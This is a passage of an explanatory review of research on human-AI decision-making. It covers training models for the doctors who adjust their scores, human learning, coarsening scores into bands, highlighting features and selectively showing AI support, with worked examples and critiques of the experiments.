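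A better ranking can also make employers choose the top-ranked candidate less often. In the example, the chance that the top candidate is busy rises from 75% to 81% with the more accurate ranking. An employer who avoids busy candidates and still considers several people on the list will pass over the top candidate more often. A website that judged its ranking by clicks on the first result could wrongly conclude that the ranking had become worse.

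These results are consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns only the decision-maker and not the people the decision affects. The results are also purely theoretical, and they assume that employers respond almost perfectly to both signals, that candidates report honestly whether they are available, and that an employer gets only one choice. Donahue and colleagues mention an empirical study of a job market where candidates could pay to signal that they were available. Most employers there seemed to prefer available candidates. In the theoretical results, employers with this preference choose busy candidates more often when the ranking is more accurate.

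## Training a model for the human who will adjust it

If a designer knew in advance how much of the delay doctors would add, choosing a score would be simple. With squared error, the best score is the part of the risk that the doctor's addition leaves out, averaged over patients with the same record:

f(x) = E[y − g·s | x].

This gives the full model when doctors add nothing (g = 0), and c + d, the reduced model with its constant at 0, when they add everything (g = 1). But designers rarely know g, and it may change when the score changes. Hilgard and colleagues developed a way to train a model while learning how people respond to it.

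### Training through a stand-in

The method repeats four steps:

1. Show people the current model's output for a sample of cases and record what they decide.
2. Train a second model, the stand-in, to imitate those decisions.
3. Hold the stand-in fixed and adjust the first model until the stand-in's decisions match the true outcomes as closely as possible.
4. Show people the adjusted model and start again, until it stops improving.

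Training a model normally involves calculating how a small change in each coefficient would change the final error. Nobody can do this for a real doctor, because no formula describes what the doctor does with the score. The stand-in provides a formula, which makes the calculation possible.

The stand-in should copy people's mistakes as well as their good decisions, while the first model should make the final result correct. If doctors overreact to a long delay, a good stand-in reproduces the overreaction, and step 3 then produces a score that compensates for it.

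The stand-in only has to show which small changes to the current model would help, not describe people accurately in general. Step 3 moves the model away from the one people saw, so the stand-in becomes less reliable and the researchers need new decisions from people. The process can also settle on a model that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. Inconsistent answers, or different kinds of people in different rounds, can make this more likely.

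Hilgard and colleagues tested the loop on real people in two other experiments. In one, 12 computer science students looked at flat pictures of three-dimensional clouds of points, viewed from an angle the model chose, and said whether each cloud formed an X or an O. At the start, a machine could classify the pictures perfectly but people couldn't make sense of them. Over five rounds of 15 pictures, the students' accuracy rose from 68% to 91%, although nobody told them whether their answers were right.

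The other experiment used the loan applications mentioned earlier, and the model gave its advice through the expression of a computer-generated face. After six rounds of training, which used about 5,000 human decisions, online workers were right 69% of the time, compared with 57.5% without advice. This was no better than the ordinary system, since workers who saw the model's prediction were right 70% of the time. However, the workers had no side information, and training for the human should help most when people have some.

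### Learning about a delay that nobody recorded

The stand-in needs some information about the delay to imitate doctors who use it, but the training data don't include the delay. Hilgard and colleagues instead use the outcome, which the hospital knows for past patients. In the running example, s = y − c − d. If two patients have the same record, with one disease each, but the first had a risk of 3 and the second a risk of 4, the second must have waited one unit longer.

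The stand-in estimates the doctor's information from the outcome and the record with a weighted sum:

ŝ = v₀y + v₁c + v₂d + v₃r + v₄i.

The stand-in then adds a share of ŝ to the score that depends on the model's coefficients. Training fits all these weights to the doctors' decisions, so ŝ only has to reproduce how doctors use the delay and may differ from the delay itself. If their decisions had nothing to do with the delay, the stand-in would add none of ŝ.

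The stand-in can be given the outcome because it is used only in training. In the hospital, the real doctor takes its place and knows the delay.

The method would miss the benefit of side information if it didn't use the outcome. The stand-in could then add only the average delay for patients with the same record. For a doctor who adds the whole delay to the reduced model's score, with the constant at 0, the stand-in would give c + d + r + i + 0.5. Its error would be 0.25, the same as for a doctor who follows the full model. Step 3 would then not favor the reduced model, although the real doctor would have an error of 0 with it.

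Using the outcome causes a different problem when outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose luck raises or lowers each patient's outcome by 1, with even odds. The doctor with the reduced model now has an error of 1, and one who follows the full model has an error of 1.25. But the stand-in can't separate luck from delay, so it counts some of the luck as the doctor's knowledge and estimates the error with the reduced model at 0.8. Knowing the delay therefore seems to reduce the error by 0.45 instead of 0.25. Luck doesn't change which model is best in this example, but a hospital that used the stand-in to forecast the benefit would overestimate it.

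### The emergency-room simulation

Hilgard and colleagues tested this part of the method in a simulation, which the running example simplifies. The simulation had the same four recorded features as the example, and the risk was the number of diseases plus the delay. The models were linear, so they added up points for each feature, and the doctors saw the points as well as the score.

Four formulas took the place of doctors. The first two use the state-dependent rule described earlier, in which doctors add less of the delay when the model gives more weight to race or income. One uses the exact delay and the other uses only whether it was short or long. The third never uses the delay, and the fourth always adds all of it.

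The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 patients, trained on 80% of each and tested on the rest. They counted a decision as correct if it put the patient on the correct side of a cutoff between risks of 3 and 4. An ordinary linear regression on the four features, used alone, was right for 89.0% of patients.

| Simulated doctor | With the model trained for that doctor | With the standard model |
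|---|---|---|
| state-dependent | 100% | 89.4% |
| state-dependent, coarse delay | 95.1% | 89.1% |
| never | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| always | 100% | 67.4% |

The always row shows the largest gain. With the standard model, doctors who always add the delay count part of it twice and call too many patients high-risk. In the running example, with the line at 3.5, a doctor who adds the delay to the full model's score would put 16 of the 32 patients above it, but only 6 belong there. That doctor is right 69% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the score alone. The trained model leaves the delay for the doctor to add, and the errors disappear.

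For the state-dependent doctors, the training had to influence whether they used the delay at all. The standard model gave weight to race and income, which discouraged them from using the delay, so they did about as well as the model alone. The trained model gave weight only to the two diseases, which led the doctors to add the delay and made adding it correct.

Training helped less when the same doctors knew the delay only coarsely, because merging its values loses information that no model can restore. In the running example, a doctor using the reduced model and a coarse delay misses patients with one disease and the longest delay. Their true risk is 4, but the doctor counts the delay as 2 and arrives at 3. They make up 2 of the 32 patients, so the doctor is right for about 94%.

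The never row shows no gain because the standard model was already the best one for doctors who follow it. These doctors repeat the standard model's answer, so they should score the same as the model alone. The results are 89.1% and 89.0%, which gives an idea of how precise the figures are. With 2,000 test patients in total, each figure near 89% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the 89.4% for state-dependent doctors is not evidence that they gained anything from the delay.

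That figure is also hard to reconcile with the main text, which describes the formula as giving the probability that a doctor adds the whole delay. This probability is never less than about 12%, however large the model's weights on race and income. If 12% of the decisions followed the always rule and the rest followed the never rule, accuracy with the standard model would be 86.5%. The simulated doctors may instead have added a fraction of the delay every time, which could leave most classifications unchanged.

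### Weaknesses of the simulation

No real person took part in this experiment, so it can't show whether doctors follow any of the four rules. The stand-in also had the right form from the start, since it adds a share of an estimated delay to the score, and the simulated doctors add a share of the delay itself. Real doctors might, for example, average the score with their own first judgement, and a stand-in built this way might imitate them badly.

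The two scores are perfect because the risk is exactly the number of diseases plus the delay, the doctors know the delay exactly, and the model can learn to count the diseases. The training therefore found an answer the researchers could have written down beforehand. This is a reasonable first test of a training method, but much easier than finding an answer nobody knows.

The comparison with the standard model is also not quite fair. The standard model had a constant and the trained model did not, and leaving out the constant is enough to help a doctor who adds the whole delay. In the running example, such a doctor has an error of 2.75 with the full model. Removing race and income but letting the constant rise to 1.5, as an ordinary regression would, reduces the error only to 2.25. Setting the constant to 0 removes the remaining error. So most of the benefit for these doctors may come from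 the missing constant, not from the coefficients that are the focus of the paper's explanation. If every patient had a basic risk of 1, the missing constant would be a disadvantage, because neither the trained model nor the doctor would add that risk.

Nobody can rebuild the data exactly from the published description. According to the main text, the two diseases and the delay are independent, but in the appendix the diseases depend on race and income, which also determine most of the delay. The appendix also defines the probability of cardiovascular disease as the income feature, which is 0 or 1, plus a number between 0.5 and 0.7. Everyone whose income feature is 1 therefore gets an impossible probability of at least 1.5. The formula for diabetes has the same error, with race in place of income.

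Both problems remain in the version that Hilgard and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. That version did correct the earlier one's claim that doctors become more likely to use the delay as the weights on race and income grow. Under the rule, they become less likely to. The perfect scores don't depend on how the features are correlated, since diseases plus delay always equals the risk. The other figures do depend on the correlations, so they are best read as illustrations.

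### Why race and income drop out

The training produced a medical score that ignores race and income, which many people would welcome, but only because this maximised accuracy for doctors who knew the exact delay and added it. Under the same objective, the score for doctors who never use the delay includes both features at full weight, and the score for doctors who add half of a coarse delay gives each feature half a point.

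The objective can even turn the two features against the patients. Suppose doctors overreact and add 1.5 units of risk for each unit of delay. The best score for them is

c + d − 0.5(r + i) − 0.25.

A low-income patient from the late-arriving group now gets a score one point lower than another patient with the same diseases, to cancel the doctor's expected overreaction. This reduces the doctor's error to 0.0625, compared with 0.1875 for the best score without race and income, so training would produce this score. If the doctor on duty doesn't overreact, the risk estimates will be too low for the patients who tend to arrive late.

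A hospital that objects to using race or income should therefore exclude them explicitly, and accept some loss of accuracy if its doctors' information is imperfect. Hilgard and colleagues warn in the earlier version that their method doesn't by itself stop biases in the data from reaching the model. They also point out that a system designed to correct people's biases must first learn them, and that this information could harm those people if misused.

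### If the doctors follow another rule

A model trained for one rule can be dangerous under another. With its constant at 0, the reduced model has an error of 0 if the doctor always adds the delay and 3 if the doctor never does. The score is just as misleading if the hospital later feeds it into a program that ranks patients automatically, because then nobody adds the delay.

Doctors in a real hospital will probably not all follow the same rule. If half of them always add the delay and half never do, the best single model gives half a point each for race and income and has a constant of 0.25.

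| Model | Never | Always | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| reduced model, constant 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| compromise | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The compromise nearly halves the average error of the two specialised models, but suits no doctor well. If the hospital instead gave every doctor the full model, and they all followed an instruction not to adjust it, the error would be 0.25. The reduced model does better than this only if fewer than one doctor in 12 ignores the delay. Training a single model on the exact mixture of doctors raises that limit only to one in 11. So in this example, designing a model for people to adjust with their side information helps only if nearly all of them do so.

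The training loop should reduce this risk, since it uses people's actual decisions instead of an assumed rule. It still fails if the people who use the model differ from those who helped train it. Hilgard and colleagues describe the human as either one particular user or a stable mixture of users. Training a separate model for each doctor would avoid the compromise between users, but every doctor would then have to make enough decisions to train their own stand-in.

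In the emergency-room version, all the doctors in a round see the same coefficients. Their decisions can show how much of the delay they add to that model, but the designer needs decisions on several models to learn how they would react to different weights on race and income. This matters for state-dependent doctors because the training is supposed to find the weights that make them use the delay.

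Other designs replace the stand-in with a fixed rule. Under one such rule, by Mahmood, Lu and Yin, people accept an AI's prediction only when their own confidence is below a threshold. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that this is too rigid. In its model, unsure people follow the AI with a probability that depends on their trust, which in turn depends on how well the AI aligns with them. On this view, a designer can't train the AI only for the cases where people are unsure, because its behaviour in the other cases affects whether they listen to it.

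### When the human learns

Hilgard and colleagues assume that people respond to a given model in a fixed way or have already finished adapting. If people keep learning, a model that fits them today can fit them badly later. For example, the doctor who adds 1.5 units of risk per unit of delay has a score that cancels the overreaction. If the doctor learns to add the correct amount, the error of the combined system rises from 0.0625 to 0.69.

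Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study a designer who accounts for human learning. Their algorithm chooses which features of a case a person may look at, such as which tests a doctor should order, and the person makes the prediction without being shown a score. Similarly, many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point better measures how uncomfortable the air feels.

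In the model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent features, all scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Feature i has the true weight aᵢ, while the person believes the weight is hᵢ. Leaving out a feature adds aᵢ² to the mean squared error. Showing it adds (aᵢ − hᵢ)² instead, because the person uses it with the wrong weight. The value of showing it is therefore

aᵢ² − (aᵢ − hᵢ)² = 2aᵢhᵢ − hᵢ².

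For a feature that raises the risk, this is positive only if the person's weight is above zero and less than twice the true weight. The same limit applied to the doctor in the running example, whose adjustment for delay lost all its benefit when it was twice the correct size.

One of their examples has three medical tests.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
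| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |

With no tests, the doctor's error is 0.14. The best choice is to order tests 2 and 3, which reduces it to 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor exaggerates its importance so much that ordering all three raises the error to 0.2525. An algorithm that assumed the doctor would interpret the tests correctly would order all of them.

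Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Ordering all three tests gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. Ordering only tests 2 and 3 gives a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns test 1's weight. If every patient counts equally, ordering all three gives a lower total loss once there are at least three patients.

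When learning is gradual, the choice depends on how much the designer cares about later cases. Noti and colleagues multiply the error in each successive case by another factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1. δ can also represent the chance that the doctor will still be using the system for the next case.

In a second example, the algorithm can show the person only one of two features. The more informative one has a true weight of 1, but the person believes it is −0.5. The other has a true weight of 0.4, but the person believes it is 0.75. If the person learns at once, showing the more informative feature is better when δ is above about 0.6, which corresponds to an average of 2.5 cases. If the person corrects only a tenth of the remaining mistake with each use, δ has to be above 0.89, which corresponds to about nine cases.

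Noti and colleagues prove that, in their model, showing people some fixed set of features from the first case onwards is always at least as good as changing the features over time. A designer therefore never needs to start with features people already understand and introduce harder ones later. If a difficult feature is worth learning, delaying it only postpones the benefit. The best set has more informative features when the designer is more patient or people learn faster.

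The algorithm's estimate of the person's weights may also be wrong. Suppose it estimates that the doctor gives test 3 a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.15. It then leaves the test out, and the error rises only from 0.0925 to 0.1. Noti and colleagues prove that such mistakes add little error when the person's weight is nearly right. They add more when the weight is far off, as with test 1. Even then, the algorithm controls only what the person sees, so it doesn't produce the kind of error that comes from leaving a constant out of a score.

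These results are theoretical and assume that people's beliefs always move towards the truth when they use a feature. That might not hold for an emergency doctor, who may never learn what happened to a patient after admission. The model also assumes that features are independent, which rules out the overlap between delay, race and income.

### When the display changes the answer

People may also respond differently to the same advice depending on how a system presents it. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls such people impressionable and proposes a way to design for them without assuming any rule for how they use advice.

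For each case, their system decides whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. A model trained on past cases predicts the final answer and the truth together for every possible set of these choices. The system then picks the set with the lowest expected loss, which includes a penalty for using the person's time. If that penalty changes, the system repeats only this last calculation and doesn't need retraining.

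The prediction model has to get the average loss right for every policy in a chosen set and for the policies that the system derives, but it doesn't have to describe each person correctly. During training, an auditor searches for a policy whose predicted loss differs from its actual loss, and the training procedure corrects the model until the auditor finds none. If all the predicted losses are within ε of the actual losses, the system's average loss is at most 2ε above that of the best policy in the set, plus a small term that depends on how the system chooses between nearly equal actions.

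Hilgard and colleagues must collect new human decisions after each change to the model, while this method can work from past records. But the records must include every action in every kind of case. A hospital that has always displayed the same score has no data on how its doctors would react to another display. The guarantee also requires many more cases if some actions are rare. The number can quadruple when the probability of the rarest action halves.

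Gao and colleagues compared their system with the best single policy, which treats every case the same way. The table shows the results for the neural-network version with no penalty for using human time. The chest X-ray scores are 1 minus the average distance between the stated probability and the correct answer.

| Task | Best single policy | Their system |
|---|---|---|
| dating paintings, accuracy | 77.7% | 77.7% |
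| detecting sarcasm, accuracy | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| cloudy areas in the lungs, score | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| heart and central chest, score | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| house prices, average error | 13.4% | 10.5% |

The first two tasks used simulated people, based on the two-stage model that Vodrahalli and colleagues had fitted to real responses. The X-ray results are more persuasive because they come from real answers by the 159 radiologists in the largest part of the experiment described earlier. The system could use the AI's prediction alone, a radiologist without the AI, or a radiologist who saw its prediction. With a small penalty of 0.02 for using a radiologist's time, the system used a radiologist in 54% of cases of possible lung cloudiness, but in under 2% of cases concerning the heart and central chest.

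However, part of the improvement comes from the choice of baseline. The best single policy, a radiologist with the AI, had to be the same for both conditions. For the heart and central chest, the AI alone scores 0.768, the same as the new system achieved while consulting radiologists in 79% of cases. A hospital could match that score by setting one fixed rule for each condition. Compared with those rules, the new system's only gain would be 0.024 for lung cloudiness, measured on 65 X-rays.

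Nearly all the gain on house prices came from choosing the right existing estimate for each house, and little came from how the AI's advice was presented. The system could use a person's first estimate, use one of two AI predictions, or ask the person to revise the estimate with the help of either AI, with no explanation or with one of two kinds. It asked for a revision in under 3% of cases. When revisions carried a high penalty and it stopped asking for them, the error rose only from 10.53% to 10.56%.

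The experiments therefore give more support for fitting the decision process to the case than for fitting the display to the person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated results depend on how realistic the simulated people are, and that the data contain few examples of some kinds of revision. They also warn that a system that learns how presentation affects people could manipulate them or increase their overreliance on AI. The guarantee assumes that people keep responding to each display in the same way, but they may not once they realise that the system chooses the display for its effect on them.

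## Changing what the human is shown

A hospital that buys its risk score from a supplier usually can't retrain the model, but it can decide what appears on the doctor's screen. It can replace the exact score with a flag or a few facts from the patient's record, or show the score only for some patients.

### Replacing the score with a yes or no

Many displays already merge scores into bands. Some dental software, for example, shows disease risk in three colours. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) worked out where to set the boundaries between the bands to improve decisions.

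Suppose a loan officer should approve applicants who are more likely than not to repay, and has no information beyond what the AI used. The officer estimates that applicants in one group have a 30% chance of repaying, and adjusts that estimate only halfway toward the AI's score.

| AI's score | Officer's estimate after the exact score | Officer's estimate after "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 42.5%, refuses | 52.5%, approves |
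| 75% | 52.5%, approves | 52.5%, approves |
| 95% | 62.5%, approves | 52.5%, approves |

If the three scores are equally common, the officer is right 72% of the time with exact scores and 75% with the merged message, which is as good as following the AI. The officer's mistake is with applicants who score just above the boundary. The merged message groups them with better applicants, whom the officer would have approved anyway, and so makes them look stronger.

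An ideal reasoner would have approved all three groups from the exact scores, and Blackwell's theorem implies that merging scores could not help such a person and might hurt. For anyone else, Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some two-band message works better than the exact scores if the designer knows the person's first judgement.

The best boundary depends on that judgement. An officer who starts at 20% would still refuse everybody when shown "above 50%", and would be right only 25% of the time, compared with 55% with exact scores. Moving the boundary to 65% would raise the 25% to 72%, because "above 65%" is high enough to change the officer's mind.

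Designers rarely know the first judgement, but Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good general choice is the boundary somebody would use if they had only the AI's score. That boundary is 50% if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and 10% if missing a serious illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

Moving the boundary changes both what the message recommends and who is willing to follow it. The AI-only boundary is nearly the best one if moving it slightly hardly changes who follows, and if the cases in which people follow are typical of all cases with that score. The second condition always holds when people have no side information, but it can fail when they have some. Suppose one applicant in ten has just lost their job and will certainly default, and officers know who these applicants are and refuse them whatever the AI recommends. Among the rest, a score of 50% means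 a 56% chance of repayment, so the boundary should be 45% rather than 50%.

### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the method in late 2024 on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged ten real applications in each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. About 66% of the applicants had repaid on time.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct |
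|---|---|
| nothing | 67.8% |
| exact score | 69.8% |
| whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% boundary beat the exact score by 4 percentage points and no AI by 6 (standard error 1.7 points for each difference). Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the gain over the exact score to 2.9 points. The specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% boundary than with the exact score. The other two boundaries didn't help, so the benefit depended on where the boundary was, not just on simplicity.

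However, the specialists had no useful side information, because the AI also had everything they saw: the loan amount and repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their job, and three credit scores. Following the AI every time would have been right for 82% of applicants. The never rule was therefore the best one, and the 50% message worked by moving people towards it.

On average, the specialists followed the message when their own first estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own view outside that range. If those first estimates had included side information, the specialists might still have acted on a decisive fact, but they would have followed the message despite many moderately useful ones.

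### Would a flag work with side information?

As a rough illustration, suppose the doctor in the running example must say whether a patient's risk is above 3.5, as in the emergency-room simulation. The hospital replaces the full model's score with a flag for scores of 3.5 or more. Flagged patients have an average score of 3.7 and the others 1.95, and the doctor treats each patient as having their group's average score.

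| What the doctor does | Correct with the exact score | Correct with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the delay (never rule) | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| adds all of the delay (always rule) | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| adds 27% of the delay (state-dependent rule) | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| guesses the delay plus 1, then gives the score a weight of 1/4 | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| guesses the delay plus 1, then gives the score a weight of 1/2 | 93.8% | 90.6% |
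| adds only the unexpected part of the delay | 100% | 96.9% |

The flag helps only the doctor who gives the score a weight of 1/4, which is too little. Even a doctor who gives it a weight of 1/2 does better with the exact score. The flag also makes double counting worse. An unflagged patient with a delay of 2 now gets an estimate of 3.95, although no unflagged patient has a true risk above 3.

If the doctor has to estimate the risk instead of answering yes or no, the flag doesn't help under the never or always rule. It raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.60 under the never rule, and under the always rule the error stays at 2.75 wherever the hospital puts the boundaries between bands.

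The fact-checking experiment of Agarwal and colleagues is the closest real test, because participants could look up information the AI lacked. Showing one of three levels instead of the exact estimate made almost no difference there. The explanation lies in V(x), people's accuracy after seeing the estimate x. If people respond to a merged message as they would to its average, merging two equally common estimates helps only if

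V((x₁ + x₂)/2) > (V(x₁) + V(x₂))/2.

This requires a curve that bulges upwards, but the measured curve bulged downwards. Participants did well when the AI was confident in either direction and worse when it was unsure. Using three bands did little harm because the curve was close to three straight lines, and merging values along a straight line changes nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that a two-band message would be best if the goal were for people to follow the AI rather than to be right. This fits the loan result, since following the AI was nearly the same as being right for those specialists.

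Side information may not be the only reason the two experiments disagree, since one used professionals and the other used members of the public. Dreyfuss and Hoong also note that a merged message may not have the same effect as its average when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, as it did for the loans. In July 2025 they were running further experiments in which people have private information, such as an interview the AI can't use. For now, the loan experiment supports coarsening only for people who underuse a model and have little to add to it.

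### Highlighting facts instead of giving a score

A system can also pick out a few facts about each case and leave the prediction to the human. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* studies this design. Highlighting shows people the values of features chosen for the case at hand, unlike feature transparency, which identifies the features a model used.

How well highlighting works depends on what people infer from the system's choice of facts. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and fills in the rest from general knowledge. A sophisticated reader also asks why the system chose those facts.

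Suppose each patient has an infection, an allergy or neither, but never both, and the three cases are equally common. The system highlights whichever condition the patient has and otherwise shows nothing. A sophisticated reader infers from a blank screen that the patient has neither condition, while a naive reader still gives each a one-in-three chance, for a total squared error of 2/9 across the two conditions.

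A system can give sophisticated readers extra information through its choice of which fact to show. Suppose a patient either has a fever or not, counted as 1 or 0, and has had either 0 or 9 earlier admissions, with all four combinations equally common. The system can show only one of the two facts. If it shows the fever when the two numbers have an odd sum, and the admissions otherwise, a sophisticated reader can always work out both. A naive reader estimating the sum has a mean squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the system always showed the admissions.

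Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, even when the system can highlight only one yes-or-no fact. The paper therefore recommends designing for naive readers, for whom the calculation is manageable when the system highlights only a few facts.

This recommendation conflicts with the paper's worst-case guarantee. That guarantee comes from designing for a sophisticated reader with no side information, and it doesn't cover naive readers. In the infection example, suppose the patient has already told a naive doctor, truthfully, that they have no allergy. When the screen is blank, the doctor now gives the infection a 50% chance, so this true information raises the squared error from 2/9 to 1/4.

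Even for sophisticated readers, the guarantee only limits how bad the result can be. Suppose the hospital in the running example hides the score and always shows the same two features. If the doctor has no side information, the error is 0.75 whichever two features the hospital shows. If the doctor knows the delay and uses it properly, the error is 0 when the hospital shows the two diseases and 0.5 when it shows race and income. The worst-case guarantee is the same for both displays, so a hospital should use what it knows about its doctors to choose between them.

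Showing only the diseases has much the same effect as the reduced model. It suits doctors who follow the always rule. It probably also suits Hilgard and colleagues' state-dependent doctors, because they would not see the weights on race and income that discourage them from adding the delay. Doctors who follow the never rule would do better with the full model's score.

The paper's main numerical test used data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and a simulated naive reader, who had to judge each home's value and other characteristics. On a scale where the error with no information is 1, showing the same ten features for every home reduced the error to 0.39, and choosing ten separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 available features was worse than choosing ten for each home, with an error of 0.24.

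These results probably overstate what highlighting can do in practice. The algorithm used each home's market value to choose the features, although it couldn't show the value itself. It could therefore leave out true facts that would have pushed the reader's guess away from the right answer. A hospital's system doesn't have access to a patient's true risk, so it couldn't select facts this way.

### Showing the output only for some cases

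Sometimes the best display is none. If people count shared evidence twice, for instance, withholding a weak AI's output can improve their decisions, as the model of Amin and colleagues implies. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, developed a way to learn when support helps. For a case with the record x, they define its value as

VoI(x) = P(wrong | x, support withheld) − P(wrong | x, support shown).

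The best policy is to show support where this value is positive. If there is a limit on how often the system may show it, the cases with the highest values come first.

Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision for the first time both with and without support. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore use cases that different people judged under each condition. They train one model to predict errors without support and another to predict errors with it, then subtract one prediction from the other. Each model estimates the probability that each possible answer is correct, and how often people err when it is. They estimate errors separately for each answer because support may, for example, help people recognise fraudulent emails but make them suspicious of legitimate ones.

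The comparison is valid only if who saw support was effectively random among cases with similar records, and if both groups came from the same population. The second condition may not hold for the image recognition data, because the decisions with and without support came from two separate experiments.

On a set of emails that people had classified as legitimate or fraudulent, accuracy was about 79% without support and 76% when people always saw an AI's answer. A policy that showed the answer for at most 30% of emails reached about 81%. On distorted photographs, accuracy was about 77% without support, 85% when people always saw a short list of likely labels, and 86% under the best selective policy. These gains over the better fixed policy are small, and the email test set had only 200 emails, so the two-point gain there amounts to about four emails.

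Showing support whenever the model was unsure of the answer did worse. For emails, this rule never did better than showing no support, because the support available for a hard case isn't necessarily good.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants in total. Either the learned policy decided when to show support, or participants requested it for up to 6 or 14 of their 20 cases. For photographs, accuracy was 80% under the policy and 77% when people chose. For emails, it was 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. The studies had no groups that always or never saw support, so they don't confirm the earlier gains over those two policies.

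Participants in the email study followed the AI's answer 85% of the time when the policy showed it to them and 96% when they had asked for it. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value advice less if they didn't request it. The difference may also arise because people who ask for advice tend to be unsure, while a policy also gives it to people who have already made up their minds. If participants had always accepted the answers the policy showed them, their accuracy on emails would have risen to 85%.

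In these studies, people and the AI judged the same emails or photographs. In a hospital, a doctor who knows about an unusual delay that isn't in the record could use that knowledge to decide when to ask for the score, but a policy based on the record could not. Letting people choose when to see the score might therefore compare better with such a policy in a hospital than it did in these studies.

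In the running example, the best policy depends on the doctor's rule. Suppose a doctor who doesn't see the full model's score guesses the delay plus 1. That guess is right for the half of patients who have one disease and off by 1 for the rest.

| What the doctor does with a score | Error if never shown | Error if always shown | Error if shown only where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows it (never rule) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
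| adds all of the delay (always rule) | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.41 |
| adds 27% of the delay (state-dependent rule) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Under the never and state-dependent rules, the hospital should show the score for patients who have neither disease or both. Under the always rule, it should show the score only for those patients who also have neither of the characteristics that predict delay, which is one patient in eight overall. Showing the score selectively limits the damage from double counting but doesn't teach the doctor to stop double counting.

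These figures assume that doctors infer nothing from a missing score. That is reasonable in the training data if scores were shown at random. Once the policy is in use, a missing score gives information about the patient, and a sophisticated doctor may start to respond to it in a way that isn't reflected in the training data.

### What the designer has to know

To coarsen the score at the AI-only boundary, a designer needs an accurate score and must know how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is, but doesn't need to measure people's biases. But to decide whether to coarsen, the designer needs some evidence that people underuse the score and have little to add. If the method of Agarwal and colleagues applies, people's accuracy at each exact score is enough to show whether merging scores could help.

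Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from the specialists' past decisions that about 45% of them would do better with a boundary of 30% or 70%. They predicted that setting the boundary separately for each specialist would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points, but had not yet tested this on new decisions.

Highlighting requires more knowledge of how people think. The designer has to know what readers infer from the facts they see and what they believe about the facts they don't see. Preferably, the designer also knows what side information readers have. The housing exercise assumed all this instead of measuring it, so it can't show whether real readers are naive or sophisticated.

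Selective disclosure requires data on decisions made with and without decision support, and new data if the model or the staff change. A hospital that has always shown its score to every doctor would first have to withhold it at random for some patients, including some whom it might have helped. The method needs no theory of how people reason, because their errors with and without support already reflect their biases and the average effect of their side information.
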